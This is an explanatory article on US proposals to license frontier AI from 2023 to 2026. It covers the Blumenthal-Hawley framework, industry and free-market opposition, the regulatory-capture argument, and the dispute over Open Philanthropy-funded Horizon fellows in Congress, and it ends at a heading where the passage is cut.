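# The political backlash against AI safety advocates and the loss of US support for AI licensing, 2023 to 2026

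## What AI licensing was and who argued for it in 2023

AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation under which a company must get the government's permission before it trains or releases certain AI systems. US support for the idea was widest in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. Senators of both parties, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and researchers at several think tanks backed it. Within a year it had little support left in Washington. Over the same period, critics attacked its advocates for their sources of funding, their links to effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good) and their warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. These attacks may have caused the loss of support, but industry lobbying, competition with China, doubts about licensing itself and Congress's usual inaction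 might have caused it without them.

### From a promise to a permit

Most of the 2023 proposals concerned frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for treating these models differently from other software. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once the public has access, and that copies spread fast. A regulator that can only punish a company afterwards may therefore act too late. The paper lists government options in order of severity, from voluntary schemes to licences.

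To see how the tools differ, suppose a company plans to rent a data centre, train a model larger than any before it, and sell access to the model a year later.

| Measure | What the company has to do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Promise in public to test the model for dangerous abilities before release | Criticise the company if it breaks the promise |
| Reporting | Tell an agency about the training run and send in the test results | Read the results, and fine the company if it hides them |
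| Registration | Enter itself and the model in an official register | Know who is building what, and penalise anyone who stays off the register |
| Outside audit | Open the model and its own records to independent examiners | Check the company's claims against findings that the company did not write |
| Power to halt | Stop training or sales when the agency orders it | Act once it has found a breach or a danger |
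| Prior permission (a licence) | Apply, show that it meets the safety standard, and wait | Refuse the application, or withdraw the licence later |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reporting but not licences. A company subject to reporting rules, or to other measures weaker than licensing, may go ahead unless the agency acts, whereas a company that needs a licence has to wait for approval even if the agency has not read its application. Much of the appeal of licensing, and much of the alarm about it, came from this difference.

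A government can also require licences at different stages. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, used Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith thought that licensing release alone would not be enough, because a foreign government could steal a finished model from a badly secured cluster before its release. Anderljung and colleagues made the same point and looked to other industries for precedents. A drug company must test a medicine properly before selling it, which resembles a licence for release. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even to test it, which is closer to a licence for development.

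They also wrote that licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and that applying it to the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Later disputes tended to obscure this limit.

In the strict sense, licensing exists only where the government can refuse permission in advance, but people used the word loosely from the start. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above some threshold of capability, treating the two as nearly the same. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) uses the clearer term "approval regulation". People still disagreed in 2026 about what counted as licensing. A Hoover Institution paper notes that President Trump's order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators, says it must not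 be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Yet the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the administration's framework for frontier models as voluntary in name only.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposes a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already told him he was on the right track. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed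 Altman on how this would work, he said he had in mind the approach to artificial general intelligence, not what models could do that year.

The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced their own plan on 8 September. It outlined a law under five headings, the first of which was licensing. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, the licensing requirement would cover "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. Developers would register with a new, independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

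The body could audit companies that applied for licences. It would work with other enforcers, and the senators wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. It would report on the economic effects of AI, including effects on jobs, and keep a public database of models and the harm they had caused. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators also proposed to let injured people sue AI companies, restrict exports of advanced models and hardware to China and Russia, make developers disclose facts about their training data, and protect consumers and children.

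The outline did not settle whether a company needed a licence before training or only before release, how large or capable a model had to be to require one, or what would happen to models already on sale. GPT-4 was already on sale, so the framework appeared to go further than Altman or Anderljung and colleagues had asked. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco group, concluded in its newsletter *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* that September that someone still had to turn the plan into concrete policy. Blumenthal wanted a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

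Others also supported licensing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed the framework, according to the Center for AI Safety, and in July Graham and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren had introduced a bill to make digital platforms renew a federal licence every year. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, as saying "I think we need a licensing regime". They also cite two polls in which respondents favoured approval of AI systems before release, by 52 per cent in January 2022 and 70 per cent in a later April survey. The executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more tentative, telling a House committee in June that the country "may need" a new body to license AI software, according to the center.

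By September 2023, senators, two large companies and several think tanks supported licensing. They agreed on little beyond the term itself. They had not settled which models needed a licence, and nobody had yet had to defend a threshold or a budget.

### Effective altruism, its critics and the word "doomer"

Many of the people who pressed for such rules were AI safety advocates, who want policy against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or the loss of human control. Many of these advocates came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that grew out of the work of a few Oxford philosophers around 2010. It first became known for recommending cheap, well-tested charity, such as mosquito nets against malaria. Some members then applied the same cost-effectiveness reasoning to disasters. If there is even a one per cent chance that a technology kills everyone alive,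 the expected toll is about 80 million people, not counting the generations who would never be born. If few people are also working on the problem, additional money may do a lot of good. The argument depends heavily on the one per cent figure, which nobody can measure. Many effective altruists kept giving to global health, but part of the movement came to treat AI as a leading cause.

Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave grants to think tanks including RAND and CSET.

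EA briefly had another very rich patron, Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to give his earnings away and became the movement's best-known convert. In 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for a charitable fund that committed well over $100 million, much of it to work on AI and pandemics. He was also known in Washington as one of the largest donors in that year's midterm elections. FTX collapsed in November 2022, unable to return its customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned, and its grantees had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would try to recover the money.

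The damage to effective altruism's reputation lasted longer. Critics asked whether a philosophy of maximising good outcomes had helped Sam Bankman-Fried excuse fraud, and why the movement's leaders had vouched for him. His trial opened in New York in October 2023, and the jury convicted him on 2 November. Newspaper coverage that autumn kept giving new material to people who wanted to make "effective altruist" sound sinister.

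Safety advocates also faced opposition from AI ethics critics, researchers and groups who care first about present harms such as biased software, surveillance and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had argued earlier that spring that talk of hypothetical future machines drew attention away from what companies were already doing to people. Some suspected that such talk also flattered the companies by making their products seem very powerful. Most ethics critics wanted more regulation of AI but objected to the safety camp's priorities and its allies in industry. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework addressed concerns from both camps, covering facial recognition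 and deepfakes as well as GPT-4.

The word "doomer" predates the dispute over AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about the end of cheap oil used it for those who expected society to collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a gloomy young man in a dark beanie who had stopped trying, and people soon applied the word to despair about the climate. These uses implied fatalism, which fits AI safety advocates badly, because someone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable has no reason to lobby for licensing. Most of the advocates called doomers thought extinction was plausible enough to guard against, and a smaller group thought it very likely.

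An essay in the magazine Palladium attributes the term "AI Doomers" to the advocates' rhetorical opponents. Its author concedes that the term is rude but uses it throughout, for groups ranging from Pause AI, which wants to stop development, to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for regulation. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says the word turns "given the evidence I have, I believe X" into a fixed trait of the person. That invites people to diagnose the person instead of answering the belief with evidence.

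### Attacks on people and objections to proposals

The word "backlash" is best kept for attacks on safety advocates' funding, motives, affiliations or temperament, as distinct from objections to licensing itself. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), for example, raised objections that would apply whoever had proposed licensing. It pointed out that a licensing scheme needs a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models, which could take years to establish, and that it might burden small developers and leave the market to a few rich firms.

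The essay in Palladium criticizes both AI safety advocates and the effect of their warnings. It complains that the "doomers" are well funded and have members in key government posts. It also argues that officials who come to believe in all-powerful AI will build it for the military instead of regulating it to a halt, which would be a serious worry regardless of who funds the advocates.

The charge of regulatory capture, meaning that rules are shaped to serve the firms they govern, can be both an attack on a person's motives and an objection to a policy. Many critics said that Altman wanted licences in order to shut out rivals. That is an attack on his motives, but it also implies a prediction about the market, which could be correct even if his motives were pure. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have dealt with officials who go on to industry jobs, but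 not with the cost of compliance for a small firm. Attacks on motives can be fair, since voters have good reason to ask who pays the people advising Congress. But attacks and objections call for different answers, so an explanation of why licensing lost support should distinguish between them.

### What evidence could settle the cause

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly require new legislation. That requirement made licensing easy to stop, because opponents only needed Congress not to vote on it.

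If support for licensing was slipping before the attacks began in October 2023, the attacks cannot have started the decline. There were some early signs of trouble. The Center for AI Safety reported that in September Hawley was already complaining that "nothing is advancing", and that Senator Ted Cruz had come out against AI regulation. But the disputes over funding broke out and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in the same weeks that Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal. Because these events overlapped, dates alone cannot show whether the attacks caused the loss of support.

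The reasons that lawmakers gave are better evidence, though imperfect. A senator who has become less supportive of an idea because its backers are now an embarrassment will seldom say so, and is more likely to mention innovation or China. It would still be some evidence if members of Congress or former sponsors of licensing began to mention effective altruism or its donors when they explained a vote.

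Other bills offer the best test of whether the reputation of safety advocates caused licensing to fail. Warren and Graham's platform licence had nothing to do with extinction or with EA, and neither did the agency for digital platforms that the Democrats Michael Bennet and Peter Welch proposed in June 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety, two bills to regulate technology companies had broad support in both parties in 2022 but never came to a vote, after the industry had spent 37 million dollars lobbying against them. Congress often lets technology bills like these die even when nobody is attacking the people behind them. Safety advocates also backed reporting rules and audits, which are weaker measures than licensing. These should have lost support along with licensing if the advocates' reputation was the problem, but done noticeably better if the problem was the permit itself.

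## Opposition to licensing before the OpenAI board crisis

Licensing had opponents from the day Altman proposed it. At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Lindsey Graham asked the witnesses whether the country needed a new agency for AI. Altman and Marcus said it did. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said she didn't think so. Graham then asked her whether a company should need a licence to produce such tools, and she answered "some of them, potentially, yes", according to the U.S. Senate's transcript.

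Montgomery wanted what IBM called precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI and mostly does not regulate the underlying model. A company whose system played a part in an election would have to disclose the data behind it and how well it performed, but would have no such duty when the same model helped someone write a shopping list. She also argued that existing regulators could act at once, and that Congress should not slow action on current risks. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Her objection to a new agency was therefore milder than it first sounded, but IBM had not joined OpenAI in asking for one.

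Some of the senators had doubts too. The law firm Pillsbury lists the Democrats Dick Durbin, Cory Booker and Peter Welch, along with Graham, as supporters of a federal AI agency at that hearing. Yet Durbin also doubted that the government could respond quickly or expertly enough. When Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy called it a good suggestion but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it. The senators voiced these doubts about the government's competence five months before the dispute over who funded AI safety advocates.

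Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group founded by the Koch brothers, came out against licensing within the week. Its paper *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argues that compliance costs would deter new companies and help China narrow the American lead. It says existing laws already applied to AI, since four federal agencies had announced a month earlier that they would enforce them against AI companies. It also calls licensing a "backhanded attempt to license speech", giving the example of TUSK, a conservative search engine with its own chatbot, which might struggle to get a licence from officials who disliked its answers.

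The argument about speech applies much more to licensing than to weaker measures, because an agency that can refuse permission has far more control over what a chatbot may say than one that only receives reports. The group questioned Altman's interest in the policy, but it did not mention effective altruism or people who feared extinction. Most of its case would have been the same whoever had proposed the licence.

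Large companies were divided. Microsoft's Brad Smith backed a new agency and a licensing system soon after the hearing, according to Lucy's *AI industry split over OpenAI's call for regulation*, a software vendor's blog post. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI, with technical help from a central body, rather than a "Department of AI".

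### Andreessen's bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a long essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on 6 June. He borrowed a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle about the coalitions behind regulation. In Yandle's account, Baptists gave the campaign to ban alcohol sales its moral appeal because they sincerely thought drink was harmful, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they profited from losing their legal competitors.

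Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who supported Prohibition. He cast people who feared AI catastrophe as the Baptists, and as the bootleggers he cast AI executives who would profit if the government licensed a few firms and kept out start-ups and open-source projects. He wanted the large companies to be free to build AI as fast as they liked, but without legal protection from competitors. He thought the greater danger was that China would win the race to develop AI.

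This objection to licensing deserves an answer. But Andreessen also attacked the motives and temperament of people concerned with AI risk. He wrote that some of the apparent Baptists took salaries or grants to spread alarm, which made them bootleggers as well, and he compared their movement to a cult. He made these attacks four months before the funding disputes of October, so the backlash began earlier in Silicon Valley than in Washington. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since his firm invested in AI start-ups that a licence might have burdened.

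### The House Science hearing of 22 June

Later that month, the House Science Committee heard five witnesses on AI, two of whom had a direct stake in open-source AI. Clement Delangue ran Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and Shahin Farshchi was a partner at Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's most recent funding round. But neither man mentioned licensing in his opening statement. The clearest doubts about it came from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, who represented part of Silicon Valley.

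Lofgren feared that Congress did not know enough to design a licensing regime, as Hendrix (2023) records in *Transcript*. She worried that the technology was moving so fast that Congress or the agencies might get the rules wrong. Unlike Altman in May, she distinguished licensing from registration. She found licensing "very daunting" because even the people who built large models did not fully understand them. Registration combined with outside audits seemed more manageable to her.

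Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on algorithmic ethics at Twitter, answered that "overly onerous licensing" would stop students and hobbyists from experimenting. She suggested that a licence might be required only once a product affected a certain number of people. Her proposal left room for licensing products used on a very large scale, even though she was sceptical of talk of catastrophe, which she called Terminator narratives.

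Delangue's testimony was harder to reconcile with licensing. When the chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how Congress could avoid stifling innovation, Delangue compared AI to software, which he said the government should regulate in its final uses and not in general. A rule that licensed general-purpose models would do the opposite. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he admitted that fully open systems can attract malicious users but argued that they also let outsiders find faults. He gave the example of University of Maryland researchers who had used an open model from Meta to study watermarks for machine-written text. He asked for better documentation of models and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

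Farshchi spoke mostly about the cost of computing. His *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2023) put the price of training a leading language model at more than $100 million and compared the concentration of computing power at Microsoft, Google and Amazon to Standard Oil. As a remedy, he proposed public computing resources for researchers and smaller firms. When he referred to the exchange about licensing and registration, he complained of uncertainty, calling the situation "still the wild west" because companies did not know which data they could lawfully use, according to the official record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

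Jason Matheny of RAND, already a supporter of licensing, also appeared. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) lists licensing among the policies he had recently recommended to the committee, but it was not among the five measures in his spoken statement. He asked for research funding, prizes, tests of large models before training and release, support for NIST, and rules requiring companies to report very large training runs and check the identity of cloud customers. These measures would have given the government more information and some influence through its contracts, but not a general power to refuse permission.

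Members of both parties worried about China but did not agree on how to respond. Lucas wanted safeguards "without overregulation". Delangue argued that secrecy slowed American researchers more than Chinese ones. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who generally supported open source, asked how the United States could stay ahead if its rivals could copy everything. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that fear of China should not deter oversight, partly because the Chinese government was itself restricting language models. In 2023 a member of Congress could have cited competition with China to oppose licences or to support controls on the release of powerful models.

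The same month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on Twitter that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", according to Politico. Critics expected Anthropic to be among the companies that would benefit from licensing. Clark also took the danger of advanced AI seriously, so his opposition shows that support for licensing was not unanimous in the part of the industry most concerned with safety.

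### How a licence could shut out rivals

Andreessen, Americans for Prosperity and several AI ethics critics all opposed licensing as regulatory capture, though they agreed on little else.

1. Part of the cost of a licence is fixed. An applicant needs lawyers, security staff and test results whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's income than of a large one's.
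3. Some small firms that would otherwise have entered the market, or trained a more ambitious model, therefore do not.
4. The large firms keep customers whom those rivals would have taken. If that is worth more to them than their own licences cost, they are better off with the rule than without it.

Suppose a licence costs every AI developer $20 million a year. For a large firm that sells $2 billion worth of AI services, that is one per cent of sales. A start-up that expects $100 million in sales and $85 million in other costs would make $15 million without the licence but lose $5 million with it, so investors decline to fund it. If competition from the start-up would have reduced the large firm's profit by $50 million a year, the large firm is $30 million better off after paying the licence fee.

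In general, the start-up stays out when its expected profit is less than the licence costs, and the large firm gains when the profit it would have lost to the start-up is more than that cost. This holds whatever Altman's motives were.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the same prediction, though she did not share Andreessen's enthusiasm for free markets. She told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, and so "it concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought any limit on who could work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already leading the field. Like most AI ethics critics, both wanted more regulation, but they opposed licensing.

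### Does a threshold answer the charge?

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, rejected the claim that the leading companies would benefit from rules aimed at frontier models. He wrote to Politico that such rules would create "unique hurdles and costs specifically for companies that already have vast resources". He argued that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they were building less dangerous systems and need not face the same rules. Levine was speaking for a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, but readers can check his claim about who would bear the costs without settling anyone's motives.

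Suppose the law in the invented example exempts the start-up's model. The start-up enters the market and earns its $15 million. The large firm pays $20 million for a licence and still loses $50 million to its new rival, so it would have preferred no licensing requirement. Levine's reply holds in this case, and Altman seems to have intended a similar exemption. Gorrell reports in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* that Altman proposed a capability-based regime at the May hearing, which would ideally cover companies like Google and OpenAI but not smaller open-source developers. Experts who told Politico that licensing would protect the leading companies were often describing a rule without such an exemption.

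A threshold protects firms that stay away from the frontier, but not those that might challenge OpenAI directly. To compete with the best models, a start-up has to cross the threshold and pay the full cost while it is still much smaller than its rivals. Americans for Prosperity argued in May that a promising small company would have a reason to stay below whatever size the law set. Waiting for approval might hurt a start-up even more than the fee, since a company with one product has nothing else to sell in the meantime.

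If Farshchi was right about training costs, a firm at the frontier already needed more than $100 million for a single model, so the price of computing would keep most people out even without an extra $20 million. This weakens the capture argument for the largest models. But a threshold fixed in computing power covers more firms as chips become cheaper, unless somebody keeps raising it. The largest companies would also have the most lobbyists present when the agency reviewed the figure.

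The Blumenthal-Hawley framework was more open to the charge than Altman's version, because it had no settled size threshold and some vendors of the high-risk systems it covered might be quite small. Levine was defending rules only for frontier AI.

Exempting developers with small budgets would not have solved the problem of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. OpenAI can switch off access to a model on its own servers, but a developer who has published the parameters cannot get the copies back, so withdrawing its licence would achieve little. A strict licensing agency might therefore refuse to let anyone publish a powerful open-weight model, however rich the developer. That would remove the free models on which many small companies build, but safety might require it if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The capture argument addresses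 the harm to competition, not whether the danger justifies that harm.

The companies' own behaviour is mixed evidence for the capture argument. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences, as the argument would predict, but Google and IBM did not want the new agency, and Clark opposed licensing. If licences had clearly benefited the leading firms, more of them would probably have asked for them. Perhaps Google expected a new regulator to trouble its other businesses, and Clark's remark suggests that he too thought licences would favour some companies over others. This is evidence against a joint plan by the leading firms, but it does not refute the argument's prediction about the market.

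### From the summer to the October essays

Support for licensing was still growing over the summer. In July, Anderljung and colleagues published their paper on frontier regulation, and Warren and Graham introduced their bill to license digital platforms. Open-source companies continued to make their case. In August, Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which had released the image generator Stable Diffusion, answered written questions from Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Brooks (2023), in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, urged policymakers to "vigorously promote open innovation in AI".

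September was the high point for licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on the 8th. Five days later the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the first of his AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators heard from company executives, researchers and advocates. The heads of more than a dozen major AI companies attended. According to the Center for AI Safety, Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The show of hands drew attention but committed nobody to a particular policy, and IBM and Google could agree that the government had a role and still oppose a licensing agency.

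Hawley, a sponsor of licensing, complained in the same days that "nothing is advancing." He still supported licensing but was unhappy that Congress kept holding hearings without passing laws, as it had on social media for most of the previous decade. Ted Cruz's declared opposition to AI regulation was a worse sign for the framework, because Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would expect a say in any AI law.

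On 13 October Politico published its report on Open Philanthropy's links to congressional staff and think tanks. The report still described Matheny and Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, as supporters of licensing. Three days later Andreessen published a second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It says little about particular laws and leaves out the careful parts of his June argument. Andreessen claims that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas includes both existential risk and tech ethics, although people working on the two had spent much of the year arguing with each other.

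The manifesto also honours two pseudonymous writers from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose movement that formed on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism. Its followers think markets and technology should develop as fast as possible, and regard attempts to slow AI as a greater danger than AI itself. Some of its early writers justified this with ideas from thermodynamics, describing growth in energy use as the natural direction of life. Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably meant only that they liked technology and disliked the people trying to regulate it. They objected to licensing at any threshold, so an exemption for start-ups would not have satisfied them.

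Andreessen had more direct access to lawmakers than the movement's anonymous posters, and he took part in Schumer's second forum on 24 October. Later that month, Yann LeCun accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. LeCun was the chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model for download in July. By then, a free-market group, a venture capitalist and academic critics of the industry had also made the charge of regulatory capture.

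### Who still supported licensing on 16 November

None of the main supporters of licensing appears to have publicly withdrawn support before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November, even after the October reports. These supporters included Altman, Microsoft, Blumenthal, Hawley and Graham, as well as researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security.

Many opponents of licensing had never supported it. Americans for Prosperity and Andreessen were against it from the start, Google and IBM had asked for something else, and Clark had objected in June. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted different rules. Five weeks after licensing was proposed, Lofgren said she preferred registration because Congress might get licensing wrong. Nearly all of these positions predate the October attacks on effective altruism, so those attacks cannot have caused them.

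Supporters of licensing had not made much progress either. President Biden's executive order of 30 October had not included licensing, and neither leader of the House Science Committee had taken up the idea. The Senate had not voted on any licensing bill, and the framework was still an outline. Blumenthal had a little over six weeks left to meet his own end-of-year target for a detailed proposal.

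## The dispute over funded fellows in Congress

On 13 October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in the capital. The fellows were technology specialists placed temporarily through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start in 2022.

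Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had announced his licensing framework with Josh Hawley five weeks earlier. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

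Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, but it had given far more to think tanks. Georgetown's CSET received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy also gave grants to the Center for a New American Security and RAND, which both employed supporters of licensing. CSET told Politico that it kept full control of its research and recommendations.

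Politico's sources had two independent complaints about Open Philanthropy. They objected to its money because it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and they thought its grantees were drawing Congress's attention to the risk of human extinction and away from the harm AI was already doing.

### Who pays a fellow and who gives the orders

Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. They then talk to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which can turn them down. Once a fellow and a host agree, Horizon funds the fellow to work there full-time for a year or two. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that fellows and their hosts decided what the fellows worked on. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year at the time.

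A Senate fellow therefore takes instructions from the office but is paid by someone else. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides. The work can still be substantial, and Open Philanthropy's page for the first cohort says congressional fellows' work includes "drafting legislation", preparing for hearings and educating members about technology.

According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies. If someone works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay, Senate rules require the supervisor to report the source and amount of that pay to the Ethics Committee. The report would name Horizon but would not have to identify Horizon's donors.

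David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to that distance. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee placing foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist who had criticised licensing, called the arrangement "kind of hidden".

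Some of this information was public. Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first fellows, their hosts and the total cost, $2,869,940. Politico learned about the OpenAI job of Blumenthal's fellow from Horizon's website. But a senator who read a draft bill from a colleague's office would have had no particular reason to look any of this up.

Offices accepted fellows because they lacked technical staff. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and according to Open Philanthropy, about 100 offices competed for 30 congressional fellows from another programme in 2019. Even Ted Cruz, who opposed AI regulation, said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge quotes the remark in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review for donors.

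### From an investment to a bill

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the conflict-of-interest charge most directly. He thought that fellows should not work on issues where their funder had a policy interest, or draft laws that might profit their backers. In his view the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". For the charge to be true of Blumenthal's framework, money and influence would have to pass from an AI investor to a foundation, then to Horizon, to a fellow and finally to a bill that helped the investor. The evidence is good for the early steps and weaker for the later ones.

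Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had a financial stake in the AI industry because he had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He told Politico that any returns would go "back into our philanthropic work". If he keeps that promise, Anthropic's success will not make him personally richer, but it will give his foundation more money to give away.

Moskovitz's ties to OpenAI were weaker evidence of a financial motive. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but its spokesman, Mike Levine, pointed out that the money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. That gave Altman a stake in Asana's success but did not give Moskovitz a stake in OpenAI's. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

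Open Philanthropy had closer personal links to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members, although Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive.

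Nobody disputes that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, but there is disagreement about how much control it had. Levine said that Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said he had run it independently from the start, and that Open Philanthropy had agreed to incubate it because he had never run a nonprofit and had not yet set one up. Open Philanthropy's page for the first cohort describes a somewhat closer relationship, in which fellows who wanted a second term needed the agreement of both Open Philanthropy and their host. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, its first funder.

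The claim that fellows influenced bills is mostly inference. Photographs from Schumer's closed AI forum in September showed two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, but their attendance does not show that they wrote anything. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories and research. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff. Rounds's office did not reply.

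Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping to develop the licensing plan, only that the senator made "his own, independent decisions on policy". No public evidence, such as a draft with a fellow's edits or an account from another aide, shows that a Horizon fellow changed a licensing proposal. Blumenthal's fellow may have helped with the framework, but it is easy to explain without that help. Altman and Gary Marcus had asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for something similar in May, and Hawley, who wrote the framework with Blumenthal, was not among those Politico named as hosting fellows. A researcher at RAND had also been sending a licensing proposal to congressional staff that spring.

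A licence would then have to make money for Anthropic, which depends on whether licensing shuts out rivals. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing in June.

Stretton's rule applies even without proof of influence. A judge who owns shares in a company has to withdraw from a case about it even if the shares would not have affected the ruling, because outsiders cannot know whether they would. By the same reasoning, it was fair to ask whether an AI investor's foundation should pay for AI staff in Congress. Politico's headline claim that the network "took over Washington" needed much stronger evidence than a conflict of interest.

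### Did the programme select for beliefs?

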